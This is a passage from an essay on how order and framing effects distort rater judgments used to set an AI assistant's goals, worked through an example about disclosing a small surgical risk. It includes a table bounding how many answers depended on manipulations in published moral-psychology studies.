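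Suppose 75% of raters say "mention it" after hearing about the right to know first, and 55% do after hearing about fear first. The order then decides the answer for at least 20% of them. If order only ever favours the argument that comes first, 55% would say "mention it" in either order, 25% would say "leave it out" in either order, and the other 20% would change their answer with the order, so their answers aren't usable. The stable answers favour disclosure by more than two to one. If some raters are swayed by whichever argument comes last, the share who would say "mention it" in both orders could be as low as 75 + 55 − 100 = 30%. Had the two figures been 60% and 40%, with order favouring only the first argument, the stable answers would have been evenly divided, and the developer would have learned nothing about which goal most raters prefer.

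The same subtraction shows how many people's answers depended on what the researchers varied in the earlier experiments:

| Study | What differed between groups | Answer counted | Share giving it in each group | Minimum share of answers that depended on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman, all participants | Which trolley case came first | Pushing and diverting are equally bad | 24%, 45% | 21% |
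| Schwitzgebel and Cushman, philosophers | "Saved" or "die" | Take the gamble | 32%, 79% | 47% |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2025 | ChatGPT's advice, with reasons | Pushing is right | 27%, 70% | 43% |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2025 | ChatGPT's advice, without reasons | Pushing is right | 23%, 77% | 54% |

These are minimum figures because people who moved in opposite directions cancel each other out. The figures in the last two rows also hold only if excluding people who had forgotten the advice did not distort the comparison.

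An answer that stays the same in both orders may still be wrong. Some raters will have ignored the arguments, and others will have read both carefully but missed a fact that neither mentioned, such as the possibility of another treatment. The developer should therefore also vary who writes the arguments, how they describe the patient and which adviser presents them. Fewer answers will stay the same with each added variation, and eventually perhaps only the easy questions will have a clear result.

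Somebody must also decide which differences should not matter. Almost everyone would agree that the order of two arguments is irrelevant, but a vivid description of a sleepless night, like the personal stories at the Dallas poll, could inform a rater or merely sway her. Choosing the variations is part of choosing a process of reflection, so Carlsmith's problem remains in a reduced form. The choice is at least visible, and people who disagree about the 2% risk could agree on the list of variations before anyone collects an answer.

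For raters whose answers depend on the order, the assistant should keep both goals open instead of counting whichever answer they happened to give. It could also ask patients before the operation how much they want to hear about unlikely complications. Their answers will also depend partly on wording, but patients are the ones who live with the result.
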